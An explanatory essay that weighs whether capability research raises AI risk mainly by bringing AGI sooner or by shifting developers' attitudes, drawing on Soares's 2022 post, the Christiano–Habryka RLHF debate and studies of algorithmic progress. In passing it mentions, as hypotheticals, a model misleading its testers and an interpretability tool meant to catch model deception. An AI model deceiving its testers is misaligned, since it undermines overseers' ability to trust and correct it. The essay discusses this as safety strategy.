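# Whether capability research does more through AI timelines or through developers' attitudes

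## The dispute and the terms it uses

Capability research is work that makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. People who think that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe believe such research needs a justification, but they disagree about how it affects the risk. Some hold that its main effect is to bring very powerful systems closer, which leaves less time to learn how to make them safe. Others hold that a single project hardly changes when those systems arrive, and that it has more effect on the people who build AI or on the order in which capabilities appear. The disagreement matters to researchers and funders who care about safety, because they regularly have to decide whether to take on projects that would make AI systems both safer and more powerful.

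### The 2022 exchange

Nate Soares argued for the timing view in an online post in 2022. At the time, he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. He kept meeting researchers who defended their work with some version of "my research advances capabilities, but it advances alignment more". Alignment is, roughly, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. Soares rejected this defence and thought most such work did more harm than good.

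He argued, without needing to dispute the claimed ratio, that some alignment progress takes years however many people work on it. He illustrated this with a toy model in which losing two years is fatal no matter how much other work is gained in exchange. A researcher who gets two units of alignment progress for each unit of capability progress may therefore be using up scarce calendar time for progress that extra people could have made anyway.

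Soares also answered a second defence, made by an imagined capability researcher who is unusually conscientious. This researcher argues that alignment is hard partly because nobody has an artificial mind to study, so building one sooner helps, and is willing to pause at the brink. Soares replied that little time would remain at that point, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at once, the field was on course to publish most of its critical insights, computer security is poor, and excited people persuade themselves that it is fine to carry on. The researcher then argues that talent and money would pour into alignment once the danger was visible. Soares doubted that the world would respond so sensibly, but his main answer was that even many more people could not speed up the slow part of the work.

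Soares aimed this criticism at people who used these two defences to justify capability work at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory FAIR and similar places. He felt much more positive about a small body of theoretical work on what minds and optimisation are, although he accepted that it too might advance capabilities. The alignment progress it offered was mostly of the slow kind, and he expected the people doing it to be more careful about what they published. So even on Soares's view, advancing capabilities is not enough to rule a project out.

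A commenter asked him for numbers. The commenter wrote that almost every action has some effect on when advanced AI arrives, but that other effects are often much larger, such as those on the attitudes of the people who will develop AI. The commenter granted that timing was, on its face, the most likely candidate for the main effect of AI research, but remained sceptical.

The commenter separately claimed that what matters is the length of time between understanding the basic shape of what will become artificial general intelligence and the arrival of strong superintelligence (the next part of this section defines both terms). The commenter put a rough value on each doubling of that interval, and suggested that some capability research could lengthen it by keeping the systems people have built close to the limit of what is technically possible.

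The two claims have quite different support. The remark about attitudes is a bracketed example with no argument or figure, and all the reasoning in the comment concerns the interval. A reader could accept that slow progress through the last stretch is valuable and still think that research projects do almost nothing to developers' attitudes, or the reverse. The interval claim compares different ways of advancing capabilities and, as the commenter noted, has little to do with weighing alignment against capabilities.

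The comment also questioned how much the harm matters. Even if Soares was right that this type of research does harm, the commenter guessed that people who share his outlook should not give up much to stop it, because they would gain far more from one person starting work they valued than from one person abandoning capability research of this type. Soares's post offered no way to check that guess, since the figures in his toy model are made up for illustration and he gave no estimate of how far any real project moves the date.

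### Capability, alignment and the people involved

Research counts as capability research if its effect is to make AI systems more capable. A team that finds a way to train a language model to solve mathematics problems its predecessors got wrong is doing capability research, whether it wants profit, prestige or a better model for safety experiments.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. A small example is training a chatbot to admit that it does not know an answer instead of inventing one. Some people call a system aligned only if it has objectively correct values, which is much harder to achieve, while others call it aligned if it does one particular task as expected. The choice of definition affects the argument about timing, since a more demanding goal probably takes longer to reach, which makes each lost year matter more.

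Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. For example, a single system that could keep a company's accounts, draft its contracts, plan its chemistry experiments and do almost any other desk job would qualify. Definitions vary. One is a system able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, though people can disagree about what counts as knowledge work. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* defines AGI by its consequences, as the thing that has very large effects on the world by the same sort of route as humanity does. A system might be able to do most office work well before it had effects on that scale, so two people can give different dates for AGI without disagreeing about what will happen.

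A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including mathematics, drug design and military planning. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they are not superintelligent in this sense because they can only play chess.

A timeline is the expected date at which AGI or superintelligence arrives. Someone who revises their best guess for AGI from 2040 to 2039 because of a new training technique thinks the technique shortened the AGI timeline by a year. Some writers use "timelines" more loosely for the whole course of AI progress, including the stretch between AGI and superintelligence. The looser use causes confusion in this dispute, because a project could bring AGI a year closer without changing the date of superintelligence. Whether that counts as lost time depends on which date is meant. The commenter's interval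 starts at a different point again, since people might understand roughly what AGI will consist of some time before they build it.

Developer attitudes are what the people who build and direct advanced AI believe about its risks, and what they will do or give up because of those beliefs. For example, the head of an AI company might watch a model mislead its testers, conclude that the next model could be dangerous, and hold it back for six months although a competitor will get to market first. A change in attitude requires both the conclusion and the willingness to act on it. Soares's imagined researcher, who is willing to pause at the brink, has both, at least in theory. But Soares doubts how long such an attitude lasts under pressure when he remarks on excited people persuading themselves to carry on.

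Developers' attitudes also affect whether completed alignment research does any good. One reader of the post objected that alignment research would not make all AI beneficial, because other companies and countries would go on training models and might not all adopt the safe methods. Another answered that if an aligned system costs no more to build and brings its owner some benefit, self-interest is reason enough to use it. That seems right for such systems, but if the safe method is slower, more expensive or produces a weaker product, its use depends on what developers are willing to give up.

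### Why the line between capability and alignment research blurs

If a team develops a training method that halves the computation needed for a model of a given quality, any laboratory can spend less on the same model, or keep its budget and train with what amounts to twice the computation. This is capability research by any standard, and it probably brings AGI somewhat closer. But it also lets safety researchers train models worth examining, which they previously lacked the computation to do.

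There is some support for that second benefit. A participant in the discussion under Soares's post gave an example from image recognition. The internal pattern detectors of a small network trained on handwritten digits make little sense to people, while those of a much larger network trained on photographs mostly do. Some kinds of alignment research therefore can't learn anything from a model until it reaches a certain level. Another participant wondered whether Soares objected only to Anthropic's work on training large models efficiently, which it needs in order to study them. Soares replied that he had included the company because the belief that alignment must wait for an AGI to study seemed common there. He added that its commitment not to advance the public frontier of capabilities reduced the damage. On that view, a training method does less harm if it is kept private than if it is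 published, so its effect does not depend on its technical content alone.

A tool for reading a model's internals might show which parts of the network are active when the model gives a false answer despite having the information to avoid it. Its developers want to use it for alignment, to catch deception they would miss by looking at outputs. But an engineer can use the same tool on a model that keeps failing at long arithmetic, find the step where the calculation goes wrong, and repair it, making the model more capable. Capability progress that safety research causes as a side effect is usually called a capability externality.

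The size of the side effect is debatable. One participant thought that "capabilities" was the wrong word for what people should fear, because scaling, meaning the use of ever larger models, accounts for almost all progress towards AGI. By that test, the training method is dangerous because it lets laboratories scale up sooner, and the reading tool is nearly harmless. The test is attractive because it depends on how a project affects the arrival date of AGI, not on how the project is labelled. But the tool passes only if nothing people learn from it makes training cheaper or models better, and related work gives some reason to doubt that. Another participant observed that many methods of scalable oversight, which help people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to check unaided, improve capabilities when they work well. If a method helps people correct a model's mistakes more accurately,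 the resulting model will tend to make fewer of them.

"Capability" and "alignment" therefore describe the effects of research better than they describe projects. The training method and the reading tool each have both effects, but in different proportions, which depend on who uses the results.

### Four questions about any project

Soares and the commenter were arguing about several quantities at once. Pulled apart, they give four questions:

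1. How far does one project move the date?
2. What is that time worth?
3. Does the kind of capability matter?
4. How much do attitudes change?

Estimating a project's effect on AI timelines requires comparing the actual world with one in which nobody did the project. If a competitor would have found the same training method three months later, the project brought that method forward by three months, but it may have brought AGI forward by much less, because AGI depends on many other things.

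Soares's case rests mostly on how much the extra time is worth, which is a separate question. He argues that calendar time is precious because part of alignment research cannot be sped up. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, which compares work aimed at early and late arrival of advanced AI, gives other reasons to want time. Longer timelines let people concerned about the risks build up resources and improve their strategic and conceptual understanding, and they give society longer to deal with the other problems that very rapid AI progress would bring. But Forethought also expects longer timelines to leave authoritarian countries in control of more of the future. Most people in this dispute think extra time is good on balance, though not all of its expected effects are good.

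The harm a project does through timing is the product of these two answers. Even a day's shift may do a lot of harm if the time is valuable enough, while a month's shift may do little if nobody would use the time well. The commenter who asked for numbers was in effect asking for both factors, since neither is very informative alone.

Whether the kind of capability matters is a question about the order in which technologies are developed. It is an instance of differential technological development, which Nielsen (2024) describes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* as slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that enhance safety. Two projects might each move the AGI date by a week, one by making models better at checking proofs and the other by making them better at acting for long periods without supervision. Anyone who looks only at the date has to treat them as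 equal. The commenter's point about the interval, that some capability advances would leave the last stretch longer than others, also belongs under this question.

The effect of capability research on developers' attitudes is uncertain in both direction and size. A striking demonstration may frighten one laboratory into caution and convince another that the technology is worth racing to build. The second laboratory could then speed up its development, so the change in attitude would also shorten timelines.

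The answers for a single project can easily differ. The training method might move the date noticeably, leave the order of capabilities alone and change nobody's mind about risk. A public demonstration that an existing model deceives its testers might have almost no direct effect on the date but change attitudes a good deal, for better or worse. The reading tool could improve the order of capabilities, if it gives developers a way to inspect systems before they have any that badly need it, and still bring the date forward somewhat because engineers use it to repair their models. Two people could agree on all these effects and still disagree about whether to fund the tool, because one thinks losing a week matters a great deal and the other does not.

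## How far one piece of research moves the date

The counterfactual acceleration of a piece of research is how much earlier AGI arrives because somebody did it. If T₁ is the arrival date in the actual world, and T₀ is the date in a world that differs only in that nobody did this work when its authors did, the acceleration is T₀ − T₁. Nobody can observe T₀, so any figure for the acceleration is an estimate. T₁ is also still unknown, so the estimate is the difference between two expected dates.

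Research can make a product appear earlier without making AGI arrive earlier. Suppose a laboratory releases a coding assistant six months before a rival would have released an equally good one. If nothing else changed during those six months, AGI arrives on the same day as it would have without the early release. The date moves only if the early release has a lasting effect. For example, the rival's engineers may skip work that the laboratory has already done and go on to the next problem, other researchers may reuse the ideas in the product, and investors may put more money into AI than they would have otherwise.

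### Direct work, reused ideas and money

In a large field, one researcher's direct contribution is small. If there are 10,000 equally productive researchers and their combined output grows as the square root of their number, one more person multiplies output by √(10,001/10,000), or about 1.00005. The square root accounts for researchers chasing the same ideas, so four times as many people make only twice as much progress. If the extra person stays for a year, the field ends the year 0.00005 years, or about 26 minutes, ahead of where it would have been.

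The estimate of 26 minutes depends heavily on its assumptions. Without any duplicated work, it would be 53 minutes. If instead only 500 people work on the problems that really hold AGI up, it rises to almost nine hours. For someone as productive as a hundred average researchers in the field of 10,000, it is just under two days. But better hardware and growing investment also drive AI progress, and if research accounts for only 30% of that progress, the estimate falls to eight minutes.

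An idea can advance a field more than its author's own labour does, because everyone who adopts it works faster. Suppose someone finds a technique six months before anyone else would have, and it makes the whole field 2% faster during those months. The field ends up about 3.7 days ahead, which is 2% of half a year, and it keeps that lead afterwards. This is a very successful idea, since in the square-root model a 2% speedup would take about 400 extra researchers. The gain is proportional to both the speedup and the time the idea would otherwise have stayed undiscovered, so if others had needed five years to find it, the gain would be about five weeks.

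People can also reuse ideas that were never meant as capability research. One commenter on a later post gave the example of ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI described the group's tests of GPT-4 in a document published with the model, and those tests apparently inspired AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal over many steps by itself. The commenter guessed that this made a difference of a few weeks at most, since plenty of other people were building similar tools.

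Secrecy limits how far one piece of research moves the date. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a study of whether developers with small budgets can catch up with the leaders, points out that a leading company may be able to stop its algorithmic innovations from spreading to the rest of the industry. An idea that stays inside one company speeds up only that company's share of the work, and competitors have to find it again for themselves.

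A striking product can attract investment that pays for chips, data centres and staff for quite different projects, and the money may remain after a competitor copies the product. Investment is the hardest channel to trace, because investors respond to many things at once. Most of the argument about ChatGPT was about investment.

### RLHF and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human ratings. People compare the model's answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict these judgements, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Much of the early work on the method came from people whose aim was alignment, so it is an obvious test of how far safety research can accidentally bring AGI closer.

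Paul Christiano started working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI in 2017. A language-model prototype that year did not look promising enough to scale up, but a larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed a first language-model project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left, and it refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released.

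Christiano defended this work in an online post in early 2023. He argued that researchers would struggle to make progress on harder alignment problems before putting the basic solutions into practice. He also argued that more ambitious proposals, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, need the same components. On timelines, he argued that RLHF was still not very important commercially, even after the release of ChatGPT, because imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good examples, worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more valuable, he argued, it also became more certain that someone else would develop it. He also thought that slower progress at that stage would lead to faster progress later, partly offsetting the delay.

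In a footnote he added much later, Christiano made what he called wild guesses about his own effect on AI progress. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 probably put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. An effect of that size is about sixty times the square-root model's estimate for four years of average work, which is not absurd for someone in the top 100 of a field that was then much smaller.

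Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, disagreed strongly. He thought RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and Habryka estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also doubted that others would have produced it soon, because Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had built the means to do RLHF, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

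Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained the model to talk directly with users and made it easy to try, and because people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, not because of RLHF. He expected that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would have noticed the progress eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He was also fairly sure that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's earlier work. Habryka did not accept this as evidence, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have been talked out of it. He would have been more convinced by RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano.

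The technical evidence in the thread was thin. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained on answers that people had rated highly and the other with full RLHF, and Christiano thought the second was only modestly better. Other participants pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data or other methods. Habryka later cited Sydney, the erratic first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a case of a company using the next best method after RLHF and getting a product it could hardly sell. But his account of Sydney's training relied on another writer's guesses, and one participant replied that Microsoft had just trained it badly. RLHF may well have mattered more for preventing embarrassing answers than for improving good ones, which would help explain why Christiano and Habryka judged its commercial value so differently.

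### From $10 billion to weeks

Christiano at first found the $10 billion unreasonable. He thought that if someone made similar claims for the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders, the release of GPT-3 and every other important event, the claimed effects would add up to far more than the total to be explained.

Habryka estimated total investment in AI for 2023 at $200–500 billion, including internal spending at companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that this total could vary by about 50% and that about half of the variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on things like which products took off. For ChatGPT to be worth $10 billion, it had to account for 8–20% of that amount, which he found plausible because it was by far the most successful AI product of recent years.

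Christiano had been thinking of a much narrower definition of investment and was probably happy to agree on the broad one. He also took back part of his objection, because independent effects add up by variance rather than by size. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

Christiano made the two best-known estimates in the thread, and both followed from this agreement. He guessed that raising total investment by 2–5% could bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He also estimated that AGI would probably have come one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release as a whole. The square-root model, applied to money instead of people, gives four to nine days for a 2–5% increase that lasts a year, so his guess about investment is at least the right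 order of magnitude if investment has diminishing returns of that kind.

Habryka's own estimate was 8–16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to fund work aimed directly at AGI, which he thought made it three to five times as harmful as average AI investment. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the competition between companies. He said he was hugely uncertain how much less AI applications affect timelines than AGI research does. The remaining disagreement was therefore mostly about what the money would do and how severe the race would become, and hardly about how much money there would be.

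These figures are for the release of a product. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so on his figures RLHF shortened timelines by at least four to eight weeks. Several teams, working over a number of years, share responsibility for that. Christiano credited RLHF with much less. These estimates are informed guesses, with no data on what investors would have done without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT is one of the most successful products in the history of AI, and even Habryka, the more worried of the two, put its effect at under four months. A research project would have to be very unusual to have nearly as large an effect.

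### Whether others would have done it soon anyway

Christiano's low estimates depend a good deal on the claim that someone else would have done the same work. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, disputed this a few weeks after his post, arguing that a field finds good ideas promptly only when many well-informed people compete to find them. Few machine learning researchers worked at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they had been under little commercial pressure. An idea that seems obvious to one researcher may therefore go unnoticed by others for years.

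Conjecture's example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a language model, knew of the technique several years before laboratories took it up. According to one reply, researchers inside the laboratories had often discussed the idea, and it became popular when models got good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had almost no effect on timelines. Both accounts could be partly right. An early discovery can go unused because nobody hears of it or because the models of the time are too weak, and publishing it sooner would have changed much only in the first case.

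Conjecture also argued that small gains made early have large consequences later, because progress compounds. It illustrated this with two exponential curves, one of which gets a small boost near the start and reaches a lethal level of capability years before the other. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that the supposedly small boost in the graph was worth a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. He added that on an exponential curve, compounding does not increase the shift in the date.

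The mathematics supports Shah. If capability C grows in proportion to itself, so that dC/dt = kC, a sudden gain of 1% brings every later level forward by ln(1.01)/k. With capability doubling once a year, that is about five days, whether the gain comes early or late. The absolute difference between capability with and without the gain does widen, which is what Conjecture had in mind when it described a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment and then compounds at 20% a year. After ten years the $2 billion has become more than $12 billion, but if everything else has also grown sixfold, the discovery still brings the date forward by the same number of days.

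Conjecture's claim holds if growth is hyperbolic, a possibility one commenter raised. If growth is proportional to the square of capability, dC/dt = kC², then a 1% gain removes about 1% of the time that remains before capability shoots upwards. That is about ten weeks with 20 years to go and about one week with two years to go, so early contributions matter much more than late ones. Growth like this could happen if AI systems take over more and more of AI research. Conjecture was defending an intuition and had no such model in mind, but the example shows that estimates of a few days depend on assumptions about how capability will grow.

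Relying on replaceability raises a more awkward problem. A critic in the thread under Christiano's post argued that his work on RLHF was roughly neutral if others would have developed it anyway, and harmful if they would not have. The response was that most science and engineering matters mainly because it gets something done sooner or better. That is fair, but it also applies to capabilities. If bringing RLHF forward by a year gave alignment researchers a year's start on the next problem, it may have given capability researchers the same head start.

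Anyone defending such work therefore has to explain why the early start helps safety more. Christiano argued in his post that it let people begin work on methods more advanced than RLHF. But he conceded that most of the follow-up work did not go well on models of GPT-3's level. He had expected debate and similar methods to work on much smaller models than they did, and was wrong by about a factor of 100. The argument against his work that he found most convincing was that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked at small scale.

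### How much safety researchers contribute to capabilities

Conjecture warned that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own effect as negligible, the accelerations would quickly add up. The total depends on how many safety researchers there are. In a separate discussion of whether safety researchers should publish less, one commenter estimated that more than ten times as many people were working directly on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to full-time capability work would speed up capabilities by less than 10%, or about 5% in the square-root model. If safety researchers instead stopped publishing, and this halved their productivity, safety research would slow by half.

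This is a strong argument against sweeping restrictions on safety research, because their largest possible benefit is small compared with the harm they could do. Someone who made a similar calculation in reply to Conjecture added that avoiding 30% of possible safety topics would do more damage than cutting safety work by 30% across all topics, perhaps two to four times as much, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics and get less out of them.

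The estimate's weak point is its assumption that safety research contributes to capabilities only in proportion to the number of people doing it. One participant raised RLHF as a counterexample, since it turned text predictors into a useful product. The commenter who had made the estimate doubted that example, for Christiano's reasons, but agreed that the argument would fail if safety research did more for capability and profit than work aimed directly at them.

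Other participants objected that counting research projects leaves out the largest effects. They argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were responsible for a huge share of the past decade's capability progress, and that people worried about AI safety were closely involved in both. If helping to found an AI company counts as capability work, safety researchers have done a significant fraction of it. One reply was that safety researchers had this influence when few other people took AGI seriously, and that one more of them makes much less difference now that the leading laboratories openly pursue it. Someone else doubted that things had changed so much, arguing that most machine learning researchers who now talk about AGI do so because it has become respectable, while those who think hard about what advanced AI will look like still provide the ideas about what to build next.

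The historical record gives good reason to be wary of starting new laboratories in the name of safety, but much less reason to worry about a typical research project. Publishing a paper on alignment is different enough from founding a company that evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

But unusual research has a small chance of a large effect, as Soares noted in a footnote to his 2022 post. A project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing AGI a year closer brings it almost nine hours closer on average, about twenty times the 26 minutes of the average person-year, even though it will almost certainly do nothing. How often such chances arise depends on whether AI progress comes from a few large ideas or many small ones.

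### A few large ideas or many small ones

Recent evidence on language models favours the view that progress comes mainly from a few large ideas, though with important reservations. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this estimated gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

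Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same score. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than half. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as one from before 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9. An improvement tested alone can therefore look more valuable than it is when combined with other researchers' improvements.

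They then trained models of different sizes and found that switching from LSTMs to the Transformer became more valuable as computation grew. LSTMs are an older design that processes text one piece at a time, while the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, compares all the parts of a passage with each other. Extrapolated to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, the switch reduces the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data saves another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted saves 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because such gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is in proportion to their logarithms, which gives the Transformer 72% of the total and the two largest changes together 88%.

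Gundlach and colleagues' result conflicts with earlier work by Ho and colleagues, who fitted models to historical data and found that improvements whose benefits grow with scale had contributed very little. Gundlach and colleagues have the advantage of controlled experiments, but their largest model had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so the factor of 352 depends on extending a trend far beyond the models they trained. Their total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, on which they did no experiments, or many small innovations could account for the gap. Their analysis stops at 2023 and measures only the efficiency of the first stage of training, so it leaves out methods like RLHF, which make a trained model more useful.

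*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) finds a similar mixture in other areas of AI. Its data include more than 10,000 algorithms for 385 AI tasks, and it attributes progress to rare radical innovations that change what is possible and many smaller refinements that build on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says sudden, broad improvements in algorithms are rare but cannot be ruled out. It adds that even a fundamental breakthrough may take a long time to have much effect, because developers have to adapt it to their hardware and existing systems.

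If progress consists of many small ideas, the model of 10,000 equal researchers is roughly right. Each person moves the date by minutes or hours, and somebody else would soon have made most of the same improvements. If progress consists of a few large ideas, a handful of people move the date a great deal and almost everyone else moves it by less than the average. A researcher who does not know in advance which group they will be in may have the same average effect either way, but they could do more than that average.

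Even a very large idea's effect on the date depends on when someone else would have found it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2017. They also cite an estimate that the computation used for notable models has grown about fourfold each year, so making up for the lack of the Transformer would have taken roughly three years of such growth. If another group had found something equivalent a year later, most of that gap would then have closed quickly. The remaining effect would be the research that people had built on the Transformer in the meantime and the money it had attracted.

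Some large ideas may take longer than others for a second group to discover. An idea whose benefits grow with scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment, so researchers without much computing power may find it but miss its value. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, notes that some innovations take a great deal of computation to develop, while others, such as ways of spreading training across many processors, need many processors but little total computation. In both cases only a few organisations can do the work. Any particular outsider is therefore less likely to speed AI up in this way, but there are also fewer competitors to make the same discovery if one laboratory misses it.

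A lack of hardware can also cancel the benefit of finding an algorithm early. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough computation to use them. In that case, an algorithm found two years before the necessary computers exist would not move the date through its own efficiency, provided someone else would have found it within those two years. The same work suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scales because they expected computation to keep growing. With less of it, they might have found algorithms that worked better at small scales. If so, no single idea is as indispensable as its measured gain suggests, since researchers look for improvements that suit the hardware they have.

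Whether a rival is close behind probably also depends on how fashionable the topic is. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They found that the concentration of attention across topics had stayed about the same for decades, then rose sharply after the Transformer appeared in 2017. AI drew 54% of researchers' moves between branches of computer science. Lu and colleagues worry that this uses up the variety of ideas that the next breakthrough has to come from, and they found no reliable way to tell in advance which line of research will produce it.

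They did not measure how often researchers make the same discovery independently. Still, if thousands of people are working within one approach, someone else would probably soon find any given improvement to it, so "others would have done it soon anyway" is usually a reasonable defence of work on a better way of training Transformers. It is a much weaker defence for someone developing an alternative that hardly anyone else takes seriously. Most such alternatives fail, but if one works, there may be nobody else within six months of discovering it.

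## What calendar time is worth

Most research projects move the date of AGI by minutes or days, and a very few by weeks. Whether that matters depends on what people would have done with the time. Soares thinks calendar time is precious because part of alignment research needs serial time. Each step in that work depends on the one before, so extra researchers cannot shorten it. Parallelizable work finishes sooner when more people do it. A thousand people can look for bad behaviour in a chatbot a thousand times as fast as one person, but they cannot make a student learn a theory, notice its flaw and replace it in a thousandth of the time.

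### Soares's toy model

Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that can run in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought 1,800 people over ten years was more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 useful person-years. The other 100 person-years form four chains of 25 years each. Different people can work on the four chains at the same time, but each chain takes at least 25 years.

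If AGI is 26 years away, forty good researchers could finish the work with a year to spare. Four would work on the chains while the other 36 each did five of the shorter pieces. If capability research then brings AGI two years closer, all four chains end up a year short, and even a million researchers couldn't finish them in time. This remains true even if the same capability research also completes all 900 person-years of parallelizable work. That is why Soares is not impressed by research that produces two units of alignment progress for every unit of capability progress.

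The conclusion depends on AGI being about 26 years away, because losing two years does harm only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If AGI were 40 years away, the chains would still finish 13 years early despite the loss. If it were 20 years away, they would be unfinished even without the loss.

Nobody knows how much serial time alignment needs, so our estimate of the chance of finishing before AGI should fall gradually as time is lost, with no sudden drop. Suppose that every amount from 0 to 50 years is equally likely. With T years to go before AGI, the chance of finishing in time is T/50. Losing two years then lowers that chance by 2/50, or 4 percentage points, whether AGI is ten years away or forty. Losing two weeks lowers it by about 0.08 percentage points, and losing a day by about 0.005. Two years would still be a terrible loss on these assumptions,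 but hardly any single project brings AGI forward by that much.

Losing a week can reduce the chance of success by much more or much less than this. The reduction is roughly the probability that the slow work would have finished in that week. For example, someone might be confident that alignment needs about 25 years (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two years). If AGI is 26 years away, they should think that losing two weeks lowers the chance of success by about 0.7 percentage points, nearly nine times as much as in the even spread. If AGI is ten years away, they should think it makes practically no difference, because the slow work will fail either way. So believing that alignment needs a lot of serial time is not enough to make time valuable; the time available also has to be near the time required.

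### Is alignment research really that slow?

Soares thinks, based on the history of science, that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts. A new generation learns those concepts, gets good enough with the field's tools to see the remaining confusion, and is still young enough to find another way of looking at the problem. He sees this pattern in mathematical analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough however large the field becomes, and he regards even 25 years as fast.

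He also thinks that some advances need one person to spend years rebuilding the relevant ideas alone, as Einstein did for general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck did for algebraic geometry. Ten people who each have a tenth of the necessary understanding can't combine it to make such an advance, because one person has to see how all the parts fit together.

These examples all come from mathematics and theoretical physics, where slow conceptual work is to be expected. In engineering, large teams have often made complicated machines reliable by dividing them into parts and testing each one, without any generational change in how people thought about the machine. Soares accepts that some alignment research is like this. As a rule of thumb, he considers work that is close to observing existing systems' behaviour more parallelizable, and work that needs a good theoretical framework more serial.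 He can imagine a very large group of people studying the first artificial mind and coming to understand it fairly well, if they had good enough tools for reading a model's internals, but he doubts that this will happen.

The dispute is therefore about whether alignment needs a theory of minds. One reader of Soares's post asked how anyone would turn high-level mathematical guidelines into instructions that a trained AI system could follow. If nobody can, the slow theoretical work might finish on time and still not help. Another reader complained that most of the ways research might help alignment lie in the future, so people can reach whatever conclusion suits their own project. That problem applies to serial work as well, because a theorist has as much motive to believe that theory is the bottleneck as an engineer has to believe that experiments are.

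Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related argument about economic growth years earlier. He thought a richer world would put more people to work on AI, which would help dangerous AI research more than safety research because safety research is harder to parallelize. Christiano appeared to reject that premise in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If both kinds of research respond equally well to extra people and money, speeding up the whole world uniformly makes little difference to alignment, since the safety work gets done sooner too.

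But a capability project doesn't speed everything up equally. A new training technique brings AGI closer without making mathematicians think faster, so Christiano's view of general growth does little to justify it. His view does weaken one part of Soares's case. If adding people speeds up alignment research as easily as capability research, a field that loses a month can make up some of it by hiring.

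### How much time current forecasts leave

A 25-year chain that began in 2022, when Soares wrote, would end in 2047, or somewhat earlier if people had already made a useful start. One group's recent forecasts suggest there may be far less time than that.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An Automated Coder would fall short of AGI but would probably speed up the research that leads to it. In August the project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

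AGI could also take much longer. Forethought compares scenarios in which AI systems can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, without estimating how likely each one is.

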